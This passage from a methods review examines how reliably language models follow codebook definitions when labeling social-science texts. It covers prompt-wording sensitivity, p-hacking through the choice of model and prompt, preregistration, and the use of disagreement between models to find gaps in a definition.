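When the category names and definitions conflicted, Mistral followed the rearranged definitions only about as often as random choice would, but the definitions still disrupted its labels. On the Pakistani reports, it reached an F1 of about 0.44 from the category names alone. If the definitions had no effect, it should have kept the original label about as often with the rearranged codebook, but it did so for only 21% of the reports.

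Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human-labeled texts from each dataset. F1 under the correct codebook improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. Under the scrambled codebooks, the fine-tuned models kept the original label more often in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the definition rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. The training examples always paired texts with their original labels, so the training did not reward the models for using the definitions.

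To train a model to rely on a policy's text, Chakrabarti and colleagues showed it the same comments under contradictory policies. A comment could count as hate speech under a strict policy but not under a permissive one, so the model could get both labels right only by using the text. On their own hate speech test, with comments and policies held out from training, the model reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for the much larger GPT-4o. The two models tied at 0.84 on an outside benchmark. The method needs policies so clear that independent readers almost always agree on the labels, so somebody has to check the definitions before training starts.

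Labeled examples in the prompt can also make a model adopt a new definition. Given a scrambled codebook and examples with their original labels, Mistral scored an F1 of about 0.02 against the new definitions. When Mishra and colleagues relabeled the same examples to fit the new definitions, its F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the codebook. The examples' labels may account for most of this effect. On two of the datasets, under the ordinary codebook, a program that only copied the most common label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral.

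### Richer codebooks

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detailed definitions lead models to follow the rules. Its codebook for political events contains distinctions that a category's name doesn't suggest. A dissident's announcement of a hunger strike counts as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding.

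Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled news reports in 15 categories. Their average F1 was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when the codebook also had examples and rules for difficult cases. In a smaller sample, reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the labels, even though the rules stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed because some labels became right while others became wrong. When the category names were scrambled among the definitions, F1 against the new definitions was only 0.08. He and colleagues warn that these prompts still used the original names in places, so the models received conflicting instructions.

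The definitions clearly helped the models when the label names had no meaning of their own. With names like "LABEL_1", F1 was 0.52 with the full codebook and 0.15 when labeled examples replaced the definitions.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Changing the definition changed some labels in the toxicity experiment, but definitions rarely determined the labels in the scrambled codebooks. The two results are compatible because Casanova and colleagues kept the category's name and broadened or narrowed its definition. The name and the definition implied the same label for most comments, and even the wrong definitions left 77% to 91% of the labels unchanged. In the scrambled codebooks, the name and the definition conflicted on every text. A definition seems to have more influence when the name leaves a case open than when the two conflict.

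Researchers often choose between several defensible definitions of a concept such as hate speech, fake news or terrorism. Mamaev and Vergani (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested competing definitions of six concepts on three language models. Switching to a competing definition always changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing the same one. So the models respond to what a definition means as well as to how it is worded, although a changed label isn't necessarily the one the new definition requires.

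Familiarity with the category probably also affects how much a language model relies on the definition it is given. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped the definitions of "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", the standard labels for whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the model's labels with the original ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, whereas a model that followed every swap would have scored zero or less. On posts about mental health, where the categories are less standard, GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

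### Trusting a familiar name

If a printing error put the description of a riot under "assassination" in a codebook, a sensible annotator would tell the team and, without a reply, would probably keep labeling riots as riots. A model's low score on a scrambled codebook may therefore partly reflect a sensible guess about what the researcher meant. Mishra and colleagues tested only models, and the event-coding study had no human comparison, so we don't know how often people would follow such a codebook.

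A language model should not rely on a category's name when a researcher has deliberately given a familiar word an unusual meaning. The Manifesto Project's entry for support of welfare includes the sentence "This category excludes education." Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B, given the unaltered codebook, still labeled a sentence in favor of more education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)".

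Halterman and Keith also tested a rule that no model could have learned from ordinary usage. They added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the texts. To pass, a model had to answer correctly for all four pairings of the original or altered codebook with the original or altered text. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly. This is better evidence than the scrambled names that the models follow definitions weakly, because the elephant rule is strange but doesn't contradict anything else in the codebook.

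### Tests on newer models

The scrambled-codebook results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, most of them small. Using a larger model did not solve the problem. On a sample of 200 texts per codebook, Llama-3.3-70B followed the rearranged definitions in 24.5% of cases for the protest and Pakistani codebooks and in none for the Manifesto Project's. The corresponding figures for the much smaller Llama-3-8B were 28%, 18% and 7%. The nine models in the toxicity study date from 2023 to early 2025. These results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the same tests.

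The closest evidence on newer models comes from content moderation, where the task definition is a policy. *LPG* (2026) reports a test that removes only the rule a text violates from the policy, so the correct verdict becomes "safe". The small model Qwen3-4B switched its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialized for moderation, switched in only 36%. Reasoning may therefore help models follow a definition, while specialized training can make them follow it less closely, as fine-tuning sometimes did for Mishra and colleagues.

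*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five moderation models on policies supplied in the prompt and found them "far from reliable". The models had particular trouble with rules that depend on other rules and with concepts that the policy defines. A new concept has no familiar meaning, so the model has to work from the policy's text.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 increasingly detailed policies for posts on the social network Bluesky. Most labels stayed the same, and those that changed mostly moved to a related category. The paper interprets this stability as a sign that the models respond to detail in an orderly way. But the labels would probably also be stable if the models had already inferred most of the policy from the category names. Testing which explanation is right would require adding detail that contradicts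 the ordinary meaning of those names.

### Models that ask questions

Most labeling prompts give a model no way to flag a problem with the definition. Halterman and Keith asked for the category name "with no other text" in their prompt for the Pakistani reports, and Casanova and colleagues required a label and a number in a fixed format. Crowd workers often have no way to flag a problem either.

In one of their experiments, Mohammadi and colleagues gave four models false definitions and asked for explanations as well as labels. One definition described a "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted. The other three models gave labels anyway, and so did GPT-4 when it received false definitions for the other three datasets. An absurd definition is also easier to notice than an incomplete one, such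 as a definition that doesn't mention strikes.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in a task where a builder places blocks according to someone else's instructions. Human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One who was told to do "the same thing" started building and only then discovered how much work had to be mirrored, whereas a language model generated a question about which way to mirror the blocks.

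*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on questions about a codebook. Two experts in mathematics education had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 categories for what tutors do. The researchers had six models label 6,595 remarks by tutors using its earliest version, in which many entries had few or no examples. GPT-5.6 Sol then received the remarks on which the models disagreed most and wrote six questions about each of 12 categories, such as what the category requires, what it excludes and how it differs from a similar one. The experts each spent about three hours answering the questions, without seeing the remarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol used their answers to revise the codebook.

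The six models then used each version of the codebook to label 4,032 other remarks. The table shows how often their combined labels matched the experts' labels.

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Revised by GPT-5.6 Sol without the experts | 53.1% |
| Revised from the experts' answers, four variants | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
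| Revised from disputed remarks that the experts labeled and explained | 64.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could find unclear boundaries, but its revisions helped only when the experts said where the boundaries should be. This fits Halterman and Keith's argument that the information missing from a definition is in the researcher's head. The experts gave the model's questions the highest possible rating for raising important distinctions that they had not considered even after six months with the codebook.

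The experiment covers one project and two experts, and 60.5% is the best result among the four variants on the test data. The experts had also finished six months of labeling before they answered, so their answers drew on what they had learned from the texts. A student who has read only a few articles might be unable to answer a model-generated question about whether strikes count, but would still learn from the question that the prompt has no rule about strikes.

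## Does sensitivity to prompt wording reveal a vague definition?

The student with the one-line prompt has no second annotator but could easily write a second prompt. Suppose "Classify as protest: yes/no" and "Does this article describe a protest?" lead to different labels for the articles about striking bus drivers. The two prompts mean the same thing to the student, so the labels may differ because neither prompt has a rule on strikes. If that inference were sound, a few paraphrases, which take little effort to write, could replace much of a second annotator's work.

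*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends a similar check. The researcher writes several paraphrases of the prompt, runs each on some of the texts, and computes Krippendorff's alpha, treating each paraphrase as an annotator. The guide presents this as a shortcut for judging whether a model codes reliably, "without the need for a validation procedure".

Sensitivity to prompt wording would reveal a vague definition only if labels changed with the wording when the definition has a gap and stayed the same when it has none. Both conditions often fail, though there is some support for the first. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, several models' labels varied more between prompts on texts that had also divided human coders.

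### Labels that move under a clear definition

Trivial edits to a prompt can change a model's labels. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) gives an example where adding an article ("a" or "the") to a category's description changes the prediction. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 16 prompt designs per task on three models from 2023. ChatGPT labeled 34% more content as neutral when it also had to explain its answers, even though asking for an explanation doesn't change what "neutral" means.

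The size of a shift in a model's answers doesn't show whether a change in the prompt's meaning caused it. Camuffo and colleagues had a model compare the same two business plans many times and recorded how likely it was to choose one of them. Asking which plan was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, moved that probability by about 13 percentage points, which is reasonable because the questions differ. Asking which plan was the better idea also changed the question, but moved the probability by only 0.3 points. Rearranging the clauses of the original question, without changing its meaning, gave probabilities 8 to 28 points away from those for other phrasings. These figures come from a single pair of texts and may not hold elsewhere, but they show that a paraphrase can affect the answer more than a change of meaning.

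Giving people the same rewordings is one way to tell whether a model's sensitivity to wording comes from its own quirks or from a vague definition. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. They used ten versions of the instructions per task. For each text and version, they collected 100 answers from each of five models and one answer from each of ten people, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

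People's answers also changed with the instructions. They shifted significantly when the answer scale changed, which is partly unavoidable because ratings on a seven-point scale can't be distributed like ratings on a five-point one. They also shifted when the instructions defined offensiveness and each level of it, so the word alone had apparently been open to interpretation. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected the models more than the people, but reversing the labels still changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels changed their choice of emotion.

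If adding a definition changes the labels that both people and models give, the original instructions probably left part of the task undefined. The researcher learns only about the model if a misspelling changes its labels but not people's. Comparing people with models is more informative than paraphrasing the prompt alone, but the human part of the study cost £2,400, so the check is no longer a free substitute for annotators.

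### Prompts without instructions

Some of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from prompts that barely stated a task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with instruction prompts. A minimal prompt gives the text followed by a cue such as "Sentiment:", while an instruction prompt tells the model to determine the sentiment and lists the possible labels.

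They wrote or collected ten variants of each kind for three datasets: film reviews to label as positive or negative (SST2), news items to sort into four topics (AG News), and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). They ran three Llama models, each with and without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. To get a label, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the label words as the next word. The table shows some results for the models without the extra training. The number in parentheses is the standard deviation across the ten prompts, so a larger one means more sensitivity to wording.

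| Model and dataset | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Llama-2-13B, exam questions | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama-2-13B, AG News | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Instructions made the exam results far more stable. On the film reviews, they helped Llama-3.1 but made Llama-3.2 less accurate and more sensitive. On AG News, they lowered the accuracy of all three models. Pecher and colleagues suspect that these exceptions are partly due to the dataset and the models.

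Minimal prompts seem to be so unstable because they leave the label words with very little probability. On AG News, Llama-3.1 gave the word "sports" an average probability of 0.00025 after a minimal prompt, and "world" 0.00005. Nearly all of the probability went to words that weren't labels. When a label depends on which of several tiny numbers is largest, almost any edit to the prompt can change it. Yet simple classifiers that Pecher and colleagues trained on the activity in the model's middle layers did well with either kind of prompt, so the model had the information it needed. Much of the instability therefore arose when the model produced its output, because the prompt hadn't established what kind of output to produce.

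Judging prompts only by the spread in their results can also make bad prompts look more reliable than better ones. When Llama-3.1 wrote its answers freely, the minimal prompts yielded the right label for 4.1% of the film reviews, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The model mostly continued the text instead of labeling it. The instruction prompts yielded the right label for 72.7% of the reviews, with a standard deviation of 21.3.

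Pecher and colleagues call the minimal prompts "underspecified" because the prompts lack instructions or label options. By that standard, the student's "Classify as protest: yes/no" is well specified, since it states the task and the possible answers, but it still permits many incompatible labelings of the archive. Similarly, an instruction to label reviews as positive or negative doesn't settle how to label one that praises the acting and complains about the plot. Pecher and colleagues found that stating the task often reduces sensitivity, but they didn't test whether a clearer boundary between categories does.

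Labeled examples may help with both problems. With two examples per category, instruction-trained Llama-3.1 improved from 84.8% to 95.1% on the film reviews under minimal prompts, and the standard deviation fell from 4.0 to 0.4. But an example shows the model both what an answer looks like and where a category ends, so the gain can't be credited to either alone.

### Stable labels from a silent definition

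The check can also miss a gap in the definition. If a model always counts strikes as protests, it gives the bus drivers the same label under every paraphrase, and alpha is high even though the prompt has no rule on strikes.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a similarly ambiguous task. The prompt showed a model short lists of numbers with one number chosen from each, such as 2 from "2, 5" and 4 from "4, 3". These examples fit both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". The model picked the even number in 94% of new lists when the examples ruled out the second reading, but in 0% when they allowed both. A researcher who wanted the first number would therefore have had no reason to suspect that the examples were ambiguous.

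In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They used three codebooks from experimental economics. One separates promises from empty talk in chat messages between players of a game. The other two grade how many steps of reasoning about other players a message reveals, one for a voting game and the other for a set of coordination games. For each codebook, they wrote one prompt with one-line category descriptions and another with the codebook's full text. They then varied the layout of both prompts, for example by replacing bullet points with prose, and the framing, for example by telling the model it is a behavioral economist.

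The table shows how many of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

| Model | Layout, one-line prompt | Layout, full codebook | Framing, one-line prompt | Framing, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

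Across the four models, 30 of 84 changes had a detectable effect under the one-line prompts, compared with 6 of 84 under the full codebooks. So a thin definition does make a model more sensitive on average, which is necessary if sensitivity is to reveal a vague definition. But most changes had no detectable effect even when the definition was thin, so a researcher who tried one or two of them could easily find no effect.

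The researcher might then miss a serious problem. On the voting game, GPT 5.4 matched the human labels for 47% of messages with the one-line prompt and for 81% with the full codebook. Yet 9 of the 12 layout changes to GPT 5.4's one-line prompts made no significant difference. Having the model reason at length before answering did not help, and it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points with the one-line prompt for the voting game.

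These comparisons measure accuracy, so they may make the labels look more stable than they were. If a new layout makes 50 labels right and 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same. Reversing the codebook entries had this effect in the event-coding study described earlier. A researcher who tries paraphrases should therefore compare the labels and read the texts whose labels changed.

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording is probably a product of prompts with little detail or small models. But in their promise task, even the full written definition may have been incomplete. Giving GPT 5.4 the full codebook text raised its accuracy only from 73% to 74%, which they attribute to the model already recognizing the concept of a promise. Adding the codebook's 21 worked examples raised accuracy to 88%. The annotators' idea of a promise may have differed from the model's in ways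 that the examples conveyed and the definitions did not.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) cites studies in which models did well with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people also ignore irrelevant instructions and do the underlying task. Labels that stay the same when the prompt's wording changes are therefore weak evidence that a person or model is using the definition.

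### Requirements that nobody stated

Even if a model fills a gap in the prompt the way the researcher wants, it may not keep doing so. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied this with three writing tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products. For each task they compiled 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as reminding travelers about visas. They stated ten of the 20 in each prompt and checked whether the model's answers also met the other ten.

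In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as giving a warning when bad weather is likely. Many codebook rules are conditional in this way. ACLED, for example, excludes strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them, and a model is unlikely to come up with such an exception without being told.

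Unstated requirements were also less stable. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama-3-70B. Between versions, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that is easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write it.

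Labeling differs from writing, so these rates don't carry over directly, but the same thing could happen to the student. With the same prompt, one version of a model might count strikes as protests and the next might not. If the student labels the 2024 articles with the first version and the 2025 articles with the second, the archive will show a false drop in protests. The student would not detect this by testing paraphrases on the first version alone.

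Stating every requirement in the prompt is an imperfect remedy because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many that the models missed had no obvious conflict.

The results on the economics codebooks are more encouraging, since GPT 5.4 and the large Qwen model did well with instructions of 1,000 words or more. The newer models, the different task, or both may explain the difference. A travel plan has to meet all of its requirements at once, whereas usually only one or two of a codebook's rules apply to a newspaper article.

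Yang and colleagues also had a program choose which requirements to state in the prompt. This improved results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements that the model met anyway. Dropping them is safe only if the full list is kept elsewhere. Otherwise, part of the task definition exists only in the current model's default behavior, which the next version may not share. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the whole list, including unstated requirements, whenever the model changes.

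### Thirty-seven annotation tasks

How much an unstable label matters depends on how the researcher uses it. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. They ran 18 models on 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the United Kingdom contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

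For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another for every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. A model's labels could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference that the human labels showed, or reverse its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

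risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so the risk was about 31%. Other large models were similar. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that Baumann and colleagues got from random labels. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing.

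Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the size of the difference was often wrong, by 41% to 77% on average depending on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) contains a similar result from a reanalysis of an experiment on science writing. The estimated treatment effect ranged from 0.11 to 0.22, depending on which of eight models scored the essays.

Baumann and colleagues then asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by choosing among the results. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, some combination could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the researcher could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without a real difference.

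These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive for about 99% (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of such hypotheses. The real combinations weren't independent, because they labeled the same texts, and their false positive rates were much higher than 5%. Still, the 94.4% reflects what someone can find by searching through 90 results, not the effect of a single rewording. It also combines the effects of changing the model and changing the prompt, and only 36% of the prompts were paraphrases the team generated to test wording.

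### How a rewording can flip a conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the variance their statistical model explained. This seems to contradict the idea that rewording a prompt can change a finding.

But a prompt can change individual conclusions without changing the average risk of a wrong conclusion. Suppose a researcher tests ten hypotheses with two prompts. The first prompt gives a wrong conclusion on hypotheses 1 to 3, and the second on hypotheses 4 to 6. Both have a risk of 30%, so knowing which prompt the researcher used doesn't help predict the error rate. Yet the two prompts give different conclusions on six of the ten hypotheses.

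The figure also misses most differences in wording. The statistical model recorded only whether a prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, so it treated two paraphrases of equal detail as identical. It included label accuracy as a separate predictor, so any benefit a better prompt had through improved accuracy was attributed to accuracy instead of the prompt. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance. The result is a good reason to doubt that careful prompt writing will prevent wrong conclusions, but it doesn't show that paraphrases are harmless.

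Very few labels need to change. Suppose the student wants to know whether big-city papers report protests more often than small-town papers, and has 1,000 articles from each.

| | First prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Big-city articles labeled "protest" | 120 | 130 |
| Small-town articles labeled "protest" | 100 | 100 |
| p-value of the difference | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The reworded prompt adds ten big-city articles about strikes. This changes 0.5% of the labels and makes the difference significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues found the most errors in such borderline cases. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' false positive rate approached 70%. Errors were less common far from the threshold, but still frequent.

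In this example, the student would find a gap in the definition by reading the ten articles. But most of the errors in the 37 tasks probably have another cause. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining human labels as correct. This also removed many of the texts that an unclear definition would affect. Conclusions still flipped with the prompt on the remaining texts, where annotators had mostly agreed, so such a flip is not in itself a sign of a vague definition.

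The filtering also makes one of their negative results less informative. They found no correlation between a task's risk and how well its annotators agreed, but agreement was perfect in most of the tasks where they could measure it. That left little variation with which to detect a correlation.

Human labels protected best against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk was about 20%. The comparison favors human labels because Baumann and colleagues used the full set of them to decide which conclusions were right, so a gap in the annotators' codebook would not count against those labels.

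The 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. The economics experiments suggest that large models released since then are less sensitive to wording, at least when they have a full codebook. But those experiments did not test whether wording affects statistical conclusions, and a wording change that barely affects accuracy can still move a p-value across 0.05.

### Fixing the prompt in advance

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results from all of them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which researchers commit to a set-up before the model that will do the labeling is released. They then can't try prompts on that model until one gives the result they want. In a test that followed this rule, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false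 result with an earlier model failed to reproduce it with the first eligible model released afterward.

This is a strong defense against deliberate searching, but it does not detect a gap in the prompt that both models fill in the same way. If the old and new models both count strikes as protests, the student's result will carry over even though the prompt has no rule on strikes.

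## Can disagreement between models replace disagreement between people?

The student could give the prompt to several models instead of rewording it. If some of them count the striking bus drivers as protesters and others don't, the student learns that the prompt has no rule on strikes, much as two friends' labels would have shown. A dozen models can also label every article in the archive, while friends would manage only a sample. But this works only if models disagree about the same texts as people do.

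### Fourteen studies labeled again

The best evidence that it can is in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, three doctoral students at Harvard, took 14 published political science studies and picked one category from each, such as negative campaigning or climate security. They drew 100 random texts from each study. The three researchers and 13 language models then used the same codebook to decide whether each text fit the category, answering yes or no. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The researchers also had 165 crowd workers in the United States each label 20 texts from one study.

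The researchers did not discuss the texts, because discussion could have produced shared rules that the models never received. Their agreement varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where it was above 0.4, and 0.28 in the other seven.

Every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. A model's average alpha with a researcher was between 0.47 and 0.64 in the first group of studies and between 0.29 and 0.44 in the second. On the texts that crowd workers labeled, their average alpha with the researchers was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models.

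Models could agree with people this well overall and still have trouble with different texts. To find out, Nakamura and colleagues scored how divided the 13 models were on each text. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, then

disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. If 4 of the 13 models output yes, the score is 2 × 4/13 × 9/13, or about 0.43. The table shows the average score for texts the three researchers agreed on and for texts they split on.

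| Studies | Researchers unanimous | Researchers split |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha above 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Alpha below 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided the researchers as on the rest. The crowd workers, who had no part in designing the study, also disagreed more where the models did. Their disagreement score averaged 0.24 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.38 on those where the models agreed least.

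An average of 0.25 is still fairly low, since a text scores 0.26 when just two of 13 models disagree with the rest. The same average could also result if the models split evenly on half of these texts and agreed completely on the other half. A student who looked only at disagreements between models would then miss half of the texts that divide people.

A smaller comparison better shows how reliable the signal is. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists with political science doctorates to label the ten texts the models had agreed on most and the ten they had agreed on least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, so expertise did not remove the disagreement. The three researchers agreed at the same rates, which means they split on 10% of the first set and 60% of the second. Disagreement between models is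 therefore a good reason to read a text, but the researchers were unanimous on 40% of the most disputed texts. Texts between these extremes would probably be harder to tell apart.

### What the disputed texts have in common

General features of a text, such as rare words, hedging or negation, did not reliably predict whether the models would disagree about it. Text length predicted disagreement only among the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the codebook's rules. In one disputed text, a British minister thanks another member of parliament for running an effective campaign. The emotive rhetoric codebook has no rule on whether routine courtesies count.

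The codebook on climate security has a more visible gap. It lists "existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as a borderline case but doesn't say which label such a text should get. One of the disputed texts, a speech about the Maldives, describes global warming as a threat to the country's existence and doesn't mention the Security Council. A human annotator who could ask questions would probably have asked how to label it.

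To test whether clearer instructions reduce disagreement, the researchers revised the codebook for a study of the advice that American presidents received during Cold War crises. Annotators had to decide whether a document was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Under the revised codebook, alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed better with the researchers, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because they could not process the longer instructions well.

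The researchers had already labeled these texts once, and one of them wrote the revision, so familiarity may explain part of their improvement. The crowd workers provide a cleaner comparison because each saw only one version of the codebook, assigned at random. Their disagreement score on the same 20 texts fell from 0.42 with the original version to 0.29 with the revision. Nakamura and colleagues credit clearer definitions and rules, but the rules are nearly identical in the two printed versions. The main addition is four example texts, two for each label, which may explain most of the drop.

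This experiment doesn't test whether the models' disagreements would have led someone to the right revision. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreements that way, but they don't say that this revision was a response to texts the models had disagreed on. The tutoring experiment comes closer to a test, because its most accurate codebook came from remarks that models had disagreed on and experts had then labeled.

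### Thin codebooks and untrained coders

GPT-5.5 drafted the 14 reconstructed codebooks with a limit of ten words for the definition and for each rule, and the researchers corrected the drafts. Some of the disagreement may come from details in the original codebooks that these short versions left out, so the study is a good test of brief prompts like the student's but weaker evidence about careful codebooks. GPT-5.5 was also one of the 13 models, so it labeled texts using instructions it had helped write.

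The three coders had no training and were not specialists in most of the topics. A trained team would probably have agreed more and been harder for the models to match. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also compared their labels with the original annotators' labels for three studies and found no more disagreement than among themselves.

They also repeated the analysis with three detailed codebooks written by other researchers, two of which have more than two categories. One is the Pakistani codebook on political violence. The second sorts sentences from British party manifestos into economic policy, social policy and neither, and the third identifies nostalgic sentences in manifestos. The models again disagreed more on texts that split the three researchers. The models' disagreement score, adapted to allow for several categories, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on the Pakistani reports,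 from 0.23 to 0.38 on the British manifestos and from 0.16 to 0.39 on nostalgia. When they used the original annotators' splits instead of the researchers' own, the difference remained clear for nostalgia, but for the British manifestos it was small enough to be due to chance. So the main result doesn't depend on yes-or-no labels or on codebooks drafted by a model.

A student with access to only one model could run the same prompt several times with some randomness in the output. In ten such runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the researchers disagreed on and on 11% of the others. But the two Gemma 3 models hardly ever changed their labels on either kind of text. Like paraphrasing, rerunning a model won't reveal a gap that the model always fills the same way.

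### Models that share a reading

The main objection to using different models as a check is that they can also fill a gap in the task definition in the same way. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would count a strike as a protest. Three people chosen at random would all give the same label 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the gap would go unnoticed. Thirteen models that chose independently with the same odds would all agree only 1% of the time, making them a much better check than three people. But if all 13 had learned from similar texts that strikes are protests, they would always agree, and adding more models wouldn't reveal the gap.

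Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies.

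Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It resembles kappa but sets chance agreement at the level expected from two independent models as accurate as the pair, so two models don't look similar just because both are usually right. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this also holds for labeling, the three best models a student could pick may be especially likely to share a reading.

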